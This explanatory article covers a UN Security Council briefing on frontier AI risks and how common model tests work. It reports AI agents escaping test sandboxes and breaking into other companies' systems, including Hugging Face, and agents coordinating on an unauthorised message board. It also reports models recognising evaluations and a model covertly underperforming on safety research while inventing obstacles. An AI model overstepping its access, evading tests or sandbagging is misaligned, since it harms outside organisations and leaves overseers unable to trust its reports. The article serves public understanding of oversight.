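# What Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked of the UN Security Council in September 2026: common model tests, incident reports and oversight

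## What happened at the Security Council on 23 September 2026?

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems their companies build. Altman heads OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and Amodei heads its American competitor Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. Both asked governments to agree on common tests for the strongest AI models, set up fast reporting of serious incidents, and take part in decisions that a handful of companies now mostly make alone. The meeting was a briefing, so the Council did not have to respond to these requests.

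### Who met and who spoke

France, which held the Council's rotating monthly presidency in September, convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The theme was "Artificial Intelligence and International Security", according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France held the session at ministerial level, which means it invited governments to send ministers instead of the ambassadors who usually speak. The United Kingdom sent its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, but China's ambassador spoke for China, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States.

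Ministers were already in New York that week for the annual September gathering of heads of state and government at the General Assembly, the UN body in which all 193 member states sit. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of that year's 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with only five delegations four years earlier. Public notice of the Council meeting was short. On 14 September, a French diplomatic source said only that a Council meeting on AI should take place the following week, as Lecourrier.vn reported in *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026).

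Four outside speakers opened the session, in the order that a French official had given the day before to the press (The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) carried it):

- Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped to found modern AI. He co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN's own expert body on the subject.
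- Altman, who came to the chamber in person.
- Amodei, who spoke by video.
- Clément Delangue, co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. He also spoke by video, over what Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, describe as a glitchy connection.

In July, AI systems built by Altman's company had broken into Delangue's company, so the Council heard from both the victim and the head of the company responsible within about an hour.

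### What a briefing can and cannot do

The Security Council has 15 members, and its job is to maintain international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

The Council's strongest instrument is the resolution. A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. Under the UN Charter, every member state must carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council can back them with sanctions. A presidential statement is a weaker instrument that all 15 members agree on without a vote. It has political weight but is usually not binding.

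At a briefing, the Security Council hears from invited people who know about a subject, and then its members speak in turn. They don't have to negotiate a text beforehand, and attending creates no obligations. A European diplomat told Reuters that the main aim of the 23 September briefing was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI slipping out of control in ways that affect the security of states. The Reuters preview appears in The Jerusalem Post as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*.

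There was good reason to hold a briefing rather than seek a binding resolution. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and each can veto a resolution. The day before the meeting, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" the technology. A binding resolution on AI companies could have passed only if the United States had voted for it or abstained, and nothing Trump said suggested it would. A Council president can arrange a briefing without facing a veto, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions.

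France also had to explain why a body that deals with wars should concern itself with software. According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, France argued that AI gives more people access to dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. It had in mind cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The diplomat quoted by Reuters gave a different reason, that algorithms interacting with one another might one day set off a war. France's argument is easier to defend because the Council has dealt with the spread of weapons for decades. The diplomat's scenario went well beyond anything that had happened by September 2026. The actual events up to then were smaller and better documented.

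### Frontier models, agents, tests and safeguards

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the same model can write a legal letter, debug a program and answer a question about chemistry, no single industry's regulator is the obvious one to oversee it. Altman gave the Council a recent example from OpenAI, which had announced that month that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

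An *AI agent* is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. If someone asks why a program crashes, a chatbot suggests a cause, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the program and tries again until the crash is gone. People pay for this persistence, but an agent that meets an obstacle may also look for a way around it that nobody intended, even though the obstacle may be there for a reason.

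A *model test*, which researchers call an evaluation, is a structured trial of what a model can do, how it behaves or whether its safeguards hold. In a cybersecurity test, for instance, testers might give an agent a practice network with a hidden weakness and record whether it finds the weakness and gets in. They normally do this in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the outside world, so that the agent can attempt an attack without hurting anyone.

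The sandbox is a *safeguard*, a measure that limits harm from a model. Training a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack is another. Safeguards can also hinder honest users. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself in July because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

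Speakers at the meeting repeatedly raised two kinds of danger. *Misuse* means that people use a model to do harm, such as developing a biological weapon. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts in ways that the people responsible for it can no longer correct or stop. The distinction matters for everything Altman and Amodei went on to request, because a measure against one danger may do little about the other. Keeping a model away from criminals, for example, does not prevent damage the model causes while its own developers are testing it.

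### Why the Council met in September

In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an essay for the French review Le Grand Continent, Barrot says he called the meeting because of incidents over the summer. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI's models got around the protections that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which were also supposed to have no internet access, had entered an outside company's infrastructure without permission. Barrot adds that both companies had already promised to make their models more secure.

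By the day of the meeting, more than these two cases had been reported. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes an earlier OpenAI incident in May, which involved RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It also includes four cases in which Claude models reached real outside systems during tests. While the Council was sitting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June.

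The governments knew about much of this only because companies had chosen to disclose it. Anthropic reported its own four cases, OpenAI confirmed its part in the May incident, and Hugging Face published a timeline of the attack on its systems. Barrot concludes in his essay that it would be naive to think that governments know about every incident. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody outside the companies can say what the true number is. For France's purpose, it was enough that these cases showed agents from two leading developers crossing the boundaries their makers had set for them, and doing so in other people's systems.

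Meanwhile, the UN's own scientists had raised the matter with member states. In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres had set up a one-year, 39-member advisory body on AI. The General Assembly went further in 2025 and created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Just as the Assembly opened in September 2026, the panel published a brief on AI agents and the risk of misalignment. An AI system is *misaligned* when its aims, or the way it pursues them, differ from what its developers and users intend. An agent that treats a rule as an obstacle to finishing its task is misaligned, even if it has no malice.

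The brief used the July break-in as an example, describing how a swarm of OpenAI's agents left their testing environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and attacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's summary. Diplomats probably cared as much about the source as about the story. Companies have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful, and rivals and campaigners have reasons of their own. A panel created by the General Assembly is harder to dismiss on those grounds, and its co-chair was the first person to speak on 23 September.

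The companies had also changed their tone. About a week before the meeting, both called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development or release of models so that safeguards can keep up. Both then released new models within the week, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

### The Council's earlier meetings on AI

The Council had held three formal meetings on AI before this one:

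- In July 2023 the United Kingdom convened the first, eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Guterres remarked that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, and warned that AI could amplify bias, reinforce discrimination and help governments to watch their citizens, according to the United Nations. China said that the technology must not become a "runaway horse".
- In December 2024 the United States convened the second, with its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, in the chair. Guterres told ministers that AI was developing faster than people's ability to govern it and urged them to set up international guardrails without delay, as UN Geneva (2024) reported.
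- On 24 September 2025 South Korea held an open debate, a format in which states outside the Council may speak too. President Lee Jae Myung took the chair, and the speakers in Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preview by an independent organisation that follows the Council, were Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University.

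Council members had also hosted Arria-formula meetings, which are informal and not part of the Council's official business. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one on AI and hate speech in December 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

Neither the topic nor the call for international rules was new in 2026. According to the United Nations, one of the briefers in 2025 had listed loss of control to the Council alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of economic, political or military power. A year later, loss of control was the reason for the meeting. Stanciuc, citing Security Council Report, describes the 2026 meeting as the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as does the Center on International Cooperation. Earlier meetings had dealt mostly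 with what people and governments might do with AI, while this one also dealt with what AI agents had recently done against their developers' instructions.

The Council had also never before called in the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Le Grand Continent's introduction to Barrot's essay. Their presence let ministers hear about the risks from the people who decide when the models are released, but it meant that two of the four briefers were describing a problem their own companies were partly to blame for.

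The Council's next session on AI, on 24 November 2026, was broader and also covered drones, military targeting and disinformation. Guterres told the ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

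## What exactly did Altman and Amodei ask governments to do?

Altman asked governments for common standards for testing AI models, fast and accurate reports of incidents, and secure channels for sharing those reports. Amodei asked for an agreement that AI must not build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, common testing standards, and a way to report serious incidents. In the published accounts of the meeting, neither man said who would enforce the standards, when governments should adopt them, or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

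News outlets paraphrased most of Altman's and Amodei's speeches, so the exact wording of their requests is uncertain. Bengio, who published his speech in full, asked for considerably more than either executive.

### Altman's requests

Altman wanted national and international standards for testing what a model can do, assessing its risks and keeping people in control of it. Stanciuc reports that common standards would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. Otherwise, a government may learn little from comparing two companies' safety reports. If one company gave its testers a week to get dangerous answers out of a model and another gave them an afternoon, finding none would be stronger evidence of safety in the first case.

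He also asked for "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, as ABC News quoted him, and for secure channels among governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. A power grid operator, for example, needs to know quickly if an AI agent has found a way into the kind of software the operator uses. The channels need to be secure because a public warning could also help attackers.

Altman was less specific about human oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, correct and stop an AI system. He said people "must remain at the centre of AI decision-making", according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN*, and warned that AI might develop too fast for people to follow events or step in.

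One of Altman's demands was that companies, including OpenAI, not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. He added that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, that would end frontier development, because nobody can show that a new model carries zero risk. Altman did not ask for development to end, and OpenAI had released a new model within the previous week. The working standard is therefore the "strong case", but who decides whether a case is strong enough remains open. Altman did say that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that democratic processes and accountable governments had to shape them.

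He also set a condition that the standards should not entrench the companies that already lead, and should support developers of both open and closed models. Anyone can download and run an open model, while a closed model stays on computers that its developer controls. The condition matters because demanding tests cost OpenAI far less, relative to its size, than they cost a start-up.

### Amodei's requests

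Amodei called on world leaders to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report. International law already covers part of this. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or produce such weapons, and in 2004 the Security Council required every state to keep them from terrorists and other non-state groups. Neither text mentions AI, and the convention has no inspectors. A new agreement could require developers to test whether a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, and to restrict the model if it can, though Amodei did not propose either requirement in his reported remarks.

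He also asked governments to work out how to verify what models are capable of. A country that limits its own companies will want proof that its rivals are doing the same. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes Anthropic as urging its rivals towards a regime of AI arms control. Such a regime depends on such checks, and Goldstein expects it to be difficult to achieve.

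Amodei then asked governments to "establish common standards" for testing and for dealing with loss of control and misuse. According to Open Magazine, he also proposed mechanisms for reporting serious incidents.

Amodei emphasized misuse more than Altman did. Bengio had warned the Council of three threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. Altman said he largely agreed with Bengio but saw two main dangers, and misuse was not one of them. This may explain why the reports of his speech contain no request about biological weapons. The difference probably doesn't reflect a deep disagreement, because both men warned that AI systems could get into the wrong hands.

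Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make sure each release is safe, but said that managing the risks was too big a job for any one company. He also told the Council that Anthropic believes it has the industry's best record of preventing these risks. The claim could be true despite the four break-ins Anthropic had disclosed by then, but governments can't check it without the common tests and incident reports both men requested.

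### How Bengio's requests differed

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show independent experts that a system is safe to train and, later, safe to deploy. Altman's standard for training sounds similar, but he named no one outside the company to judge whether it is met. A developer that assesses its own system does so under commercial pressure. Independent experts are free of that pressure, but they need access to the model and enough skill to question the company's claims.

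Checking at two stages also matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A check only before public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Compulsory insurance would mean that insurers also judged developers from outside, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. Insurance works less well for the worst cases, because no insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale the speakers described, so premiums would understate the danger.

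Bengio wanted developers to monitor and report every security incident, using a common definition and a shared mechanism. The definition matters because even a fast reporting system is of little use if it excludes prominent incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known incident of the year, did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

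| Subject | Altman | Amodei | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Common standards for testing capabilities and assessing risks | Common standards for testing | Proof to independent experts before training and before deployment |
| Incidents | "Accurate and speedy" reports; secure channels | Mechanisms for reporting serious incidents | Reports of all security incidents; a common definition; a shared mechanism |
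| Verification | Standards that let countries compare evidence and verify compliance | Ways to verify what models can do | Scientific independence from the companies |
| Limits on development | No training without a strong case for human control | No use of AI to build biological weapons | No system that could cause large-scale harm |
| Legal means | National and international standards | International agreements | Licences, liability insurance and international agreements |

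Bengio also disagreed with the companies about how much governments should rely on their promises. Both executives told the Council they would slow down when necessary. Bengio said that they were able to, but that governments shouldn't count on them to do it.

### OpenAI's standards proposal

On 21 September, two days before the meeting, OpenAI set out a more detailed plan in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. One part is on a mechanism for setting national and international standards, and another is on common measurements and incident reports. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that Altman would cover the plan in his speech.

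The plan focuses on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces the next generation of AI. A model might design experiments, write training code and judge the results, producing a more skilled model that would then do the same. OpenAI warned that people could become unable to oversee research they no longer understood, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a preview of such risks, but said self-improvement had not directly caused it.

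OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. But the same document also lists building an automated AI researcher, with people still in the loop, as one of the company's main goals. OpenAI is asking for rules on a technology it intends to develop, so it knows the subject well but also has a stake in how strict the rules are.

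Constantin lists three areas that the standards could cover:

- **Progress towards self-improvement.** Companies would measure how much research AI systems carry out autonomously inside their own walls. Outsiders currently have little way of knowing this.
- **Human oversight.** The standards would specify which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person.
- **Incidents.** Companies and governments would classify, track and report incidents on a common scale of severity. An OpenAI official told Curi that the standards should apply to incidents in test settings before deployment as well as to those in the real world.

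The work would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and through national industry bodies. It would build on a network of AI safety institutes that study and test models in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also wanted the standard-setters to consult academics, independent experts and developers of open and closed models.

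China is not on that list, which is a serious weakness in a plan for global standards. A separate arrangement between the US and China might fill part of the gap. Curi reports that, the weekend before the meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that posed a risk to national security.

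The standards would have no legal force of their own. OpenAI wrote that they would "not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that national governments would decide whether to write them into law. This is the sharpest difference from Bengio, who asked for licences two days later. OpenAI pointed to aviation and financial stability as fields in which countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. The aviation comparison only partly fits, because national regulators can ground an aircraft that fails to meet their rules, in addition to sharing standards set by a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization. OpenAI's plan includes shared standards, but a regulator could stop a model from being used only in a country that had passed a law allowing it.

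### Earlier versions of the requests

Altman had asked for something stronger at a summit in New Delhi in February. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*, he proposed a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He developed the idea in an article for the Financial Times on 1 July, after executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met world leaders at a Group of Seven summit in France.

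Altman proposed an international forum under American leadership, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Government representatives and independent experts would set standards and analyse the capabilities and risks of models. The forum would then make the technology available to the countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. Altman thought it could also act as a check on the labs and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely.

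The forum would have offered access to the best models to persuade countries to accept the standards without a treaty obliging them to. The drawback is that the United States, as leader of the forum and home of the leading companies, would have had great influence over who received the models. As Constantin describes it, the September plan does not offer access as a reward, and countries would adopt the standards only if they saw merit in them.

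OpenAI took a tougher position in the United States. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules. They would apply to the handful of well-funded laboratories that develop the most capable models, and would include common tests, independent assessments and clear requirements for reporting incidents. He also wanted a rule covering incidents much like the Hugging Face break-in. If a company's models got around an organisation's security without permission and then accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information, the company would have to give that organisation prompt written notice.

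The same statement contains an early version of Altman's list for the Security Council. Lehane promised to argue for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities, managing risk and preserving human control. He also wanted countries to agree on when and how development should slow or stop. A common rule for stopping would be the most consequential item, but it is not among the three areas in the proposal OpenAI published 12 days later. OpenAI thus wanted binding rules in the United States and voluntary common methods between countries. The two positions are compatible, but a company in a country without binding rules could ignore the common methods.

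Amodei, too, had gone further in print. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described political institutions as slow and wrote that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He called for mandatory third-party testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government should be able to "block or deter deployment", according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. The reports of his speech to the Council don't mention this power.

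By July, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published overlapping proposals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that all three wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release, and a body to set standards, certify compliance and limit access to models it deemed too dangerous. They wanted the United States to take the lead and the rules to cover only the small class of models that could cause a catastrophe.

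They disagreed about who should have the final say, and each had a different existing institution in mind:

- Amodei favoured something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a US government agency. It could block a release from its first day.
- Hassabis preferred a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Reviews would be voluntary at first and could become a condition of selling a model.
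- Altman's model was the IAEA, with access to frontier models and markets as the means of pressure.

Hassabis's idea seems to have advanced furthest among the companies. On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with its rivals on a standards body, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they were exploring self-regulation modelled on that of brokers. Axios also reports that critics fear *regulatory capture*, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the largest companies from competition. The three competitors' agreement on rules is some evidence that they take the risks seriously, but weaker evidence that the rules are good, since all three can afford to comply.

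### What the requests left open

In the chamber, both executives asked for less than they had in writing. A plausible reason is that the US government was hostile to global regulation of AI and would find less to reject in a request for shared methods than in one for an international regulator. The drawback was that the requests included little detail about how anyone would put them into practice.

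The biggest gap is enforcement. Altman wanted countries to be able to verify compliance but did not say who would do it. SiliconANGLE had raised the same problem about his July forum, saying that inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders can hardly see into the data centres where companies train models. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued at the time that the Group of Seven should accept the companies' help with standards only if the resulting agreement could be enforced.

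The UN's role is also unclear. According to an Associated Press report on ABC News, both men said that countries must set safeguards "of some kind" through the Security Council. Yet OpenAI's written plan would run the work through an American agency, and the US was also to lead Altman's forum. Altman most likely wanted the Council members' political support and expected the technical work to happen elsewhere. Bengio gave the Council no specific task either, although he wanted international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design.

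Neither executive is on record as naming a threshold for test results or incidents. A government still has to decide which results on the common tests should delay a model or stop it. It also has to decide what counts as a "serious" incident, which could mean a successful break-in, an attempted one, or only an event that injures people or causes heavy losses.

Altman and Amodei set no timetable for governments to agree, and "speedy" could mean hours or weeks. OpenAI had been more specific two weeks earlier, when Lehane urged Congress to pass a law before it adjourned.

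The earlier texts at least implied penalties. A country outside Altman's forum would have gone without the best models, under Amodei's June proposal a government could have kept a dangerous model off the market, and a regulator could withdraw Bengio's licences. Under the requests Altman and Amodei reportedly made on 23 September, a company that hid an incident or trained a model with only a weak safety case would risk little more than bad publicity, unless its own government had already made that illegal.

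## How would common model tests work, and what could they show?

A common model test would put every developer's model through the same tasks under the same conditions, so that governments could compare models and apply the same consequences to the same results. One working demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. Showing that a model is safe is much harder, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or too few times, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

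By early December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were openly disagreeing about what common testing standards should measure.

### From a feared harm to a decision

Suppose governments want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the danger Amodei singled out. Their testers would go through six steps:

1. They choose the harm and describe who might cause it, for example people with basic technical training and no specialist colleagues.
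2. They write tasks that stand in for what those people would have to do, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts.
3. They draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call *elicitation*. They give the model tools and time, and try several ways of asking.
4. They score the results, with an answer key or with expert graders.
5. They compare the score with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which stricter safeguards, or a halt, become due.
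6. Somebody decides what follows: release, release with more safeguards, or no release.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped found, describes a version of this test with human volunteers. Novices, some with access to a model and some without, simulate a core sequence of steps in a biological attack, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

An invented example shows how much depends on the fifth step. Suppose 8 of 40 novices (20%) succeed with only a search engine, and 20 of another 40 (50%) succeed when they also have the model. The model would cross a threshold set at doubling the success rate, but not one that requires most novices to succeed. With groups this small, the true increase could lie anywhere between about 10 and 50 percentage points (at 95% confidence), so the testers would probably want more volunteers before anyone acted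 on the result.

Some developers already publish safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities they would consider intolerable without enough safeguards, and that link test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model. Setting thresholds in advance matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to decide that a worrying score falls just below the threshold. But each company sets its own thresholds, and a common standard would need ones that apply to all of them.

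### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A *capability test* measures the most a model can do. Refusals can distort the result, because a model that refuses to answer a chemistry question scores zero even if someone who got around the refusal could get the answer. Google DeepMind has therefore been unusually helpful in letting some outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Testers with only an ordinary user's access can miss abilities that real users discover later, after months of experimenting.

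A *safeguard test* must use the model as the public will get it, with every filter in place. Testers attack it and record how much effort it takes to get forbidden answers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Reporting the time needed is more useful than a simple "fail" because it helps a government judge what sort of attacker the safeguards would stop.

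A *behaviour test* measures what a model does when it has a chance to break a rule. Testers might give an agent a job that it can finish faster by ignoring an instruction, and count how often it does so. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI had introduced a mandatory test of this kind for its GPT-6 Astra model before letting more of its own staff use it.

A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had the skill to get in and ignored the limits on their task, and the barriers around them failed. A capability test alone would have revealed only the agents' skill.

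### Why testers have to use the same method

Two honest testers can put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold. Say a model succeeds at a hacking task on 20% of single attempts, and the threshold is a 50% success rate. One tester allows a single attempt and reports 20%, comfortably below the line. Another allows ten attempts and counts a success if any of them works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the model succeeds at least once with a probability of

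1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

Even four attempts are enough to cross the line, since 1 − 0.8^4 is about 59%.

Which figure matters more depends on the harm. A hacker can let an agent try all night and will see at once when it gets in, so the figure for many attempts better reflects the danger. Someone following instructions for growing a pathogen may not learn for weeks that a step went wrong, so the single-attempt figure is more relevant.

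The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but often they aren't. Across a set of tasks, a model may average 20% because it always solves one task in five and never solves the others. Extra attempts then don't help it, and both testers would report 20%. Readers can tell this case from one with independent attempts only if the testers publish results for each task.

A score therefore means little without an account of how the testers got it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a report on a frontier model increasingly needs to disclose:

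- the system that the testers examined
- the tools it could use and the software that connected it to the tasks
- the methods for drawing out its capabilities
- the resources available to it
- the checks that the testers ran on their own results

A reader could see from the list if one tester made one attempt and the other made ten, but getting both to make the same number would require a common standard.

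Even well-standardised tests become less useful as models improve. One of the best-known is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing gets 25%. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, GPT-3 scored 43.9% when MMLU came out in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Near that limit, a strong model and a much stronger one get similar scores. An international agreement that named particular questions would be out of date within a few years, so governments would also have to agree on who may replace them. Some of the questions would have to stay secret, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill being tested.

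### How much a clean result proves

If a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests that testers send it, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A model that fails once in every thousand requests would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record, because 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure.

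If people sent a popular chatbot a million such requests a year, a 0.1% failure rate might mean 1,000 dangerous answers. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

And the bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Attackers search for the rare wording that gets through, and once they find it they can reuse it and share it. The 3,000 trials could easily miss such a wording. The measured failure rate would then be zero, while the rate for a determined attacker would be close to 100%. Safeguard tests therefore need both long lists of prepared questions and people who actively try to break the model.

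Altman told the Council that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe would be too high. A common model test can't show that the risk is below that level, because it measures only how often a model gives a bad answer, and the risk also depends on what people and other systems do with the answer. Test results can be part of a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but someone still has to explain why the results support that conclusion.

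### Joint tests and standards bodies

Government testers have worked on common methods since 2024. The international network of AI institutes, which OpenAI's September plan would build on, has carried out three joint exercises:

- In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They tested general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and the tendency to make up answers that a supplied text didn't support.
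- In a second exercise, which Singapore's institute led and whose results appeared in June 2025, testers put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Human graders and an AI model both scored the answers.
- In July 2025 the network turned to agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity.

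The most useful findings are about testing itself. In the second exercise, safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI grader and the human graders sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was safe. A country that relied on an AI grader could therefore reach a different verdict from one that used human graders. The participants recommended clearer instructions for human graders and translations that suit the local culture. In the exercise on agents, they focused more on working out how to run such tests than on the scores.

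The exercises did much less than Altman and Amodei asked for. They helped testers compare methods, but they did not set thresholds that would give a government grounds to delay a release. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that fits this technical role.

The US and UK institutes have gone further with individual companies. In late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with each institute using its own set of tasks. OpenAI's partnerships with the two institutes covered frontier capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI says they led to concrete improvements in its systems. This is good evidence that outside testers find things a developer has missed, but it doesn't show what happens when a test result would block a release.

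Standards bodies are trying to turn this experience into written rules. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission share a subcommittee on AI, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology leads a consortium. OpenAI takes part in both. It also helped found the Appia Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared technology projects. Appia aims to translate international standards into criteria that an outside assessor can check, so that institutions in one country can trust an assessment from another. When OpenAI announced its part in Appia in mid-2026, the foundation had not yet developed its specifications.

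Criteria like these could determine how many attempts a model gets. Choosing the threshold is a political decision about how much risk to accept, and a technical body has no special authority to make it.

Six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Its safety standards include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but the standards are voluntary. Audits will make the companies' results easier to compare only if the auditors agree on a method.

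### Models that recognise tests or hold back

All these tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use, but models can often tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Models recognised tests of agents more easily than tests of chatbots, which matters here because agents caused the incidents that brought the Council together.

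If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results overstate its safety. Testers can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work. But a realistic test of an agent needs realistic tools and networks, which can lead to break-ins like the summer's if the barrier between the test and the real internet fails.

OpenAI described a different problem on 4 November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research without saying so, abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. The earlier GPT-5.6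 Sol showed essentially no gap.

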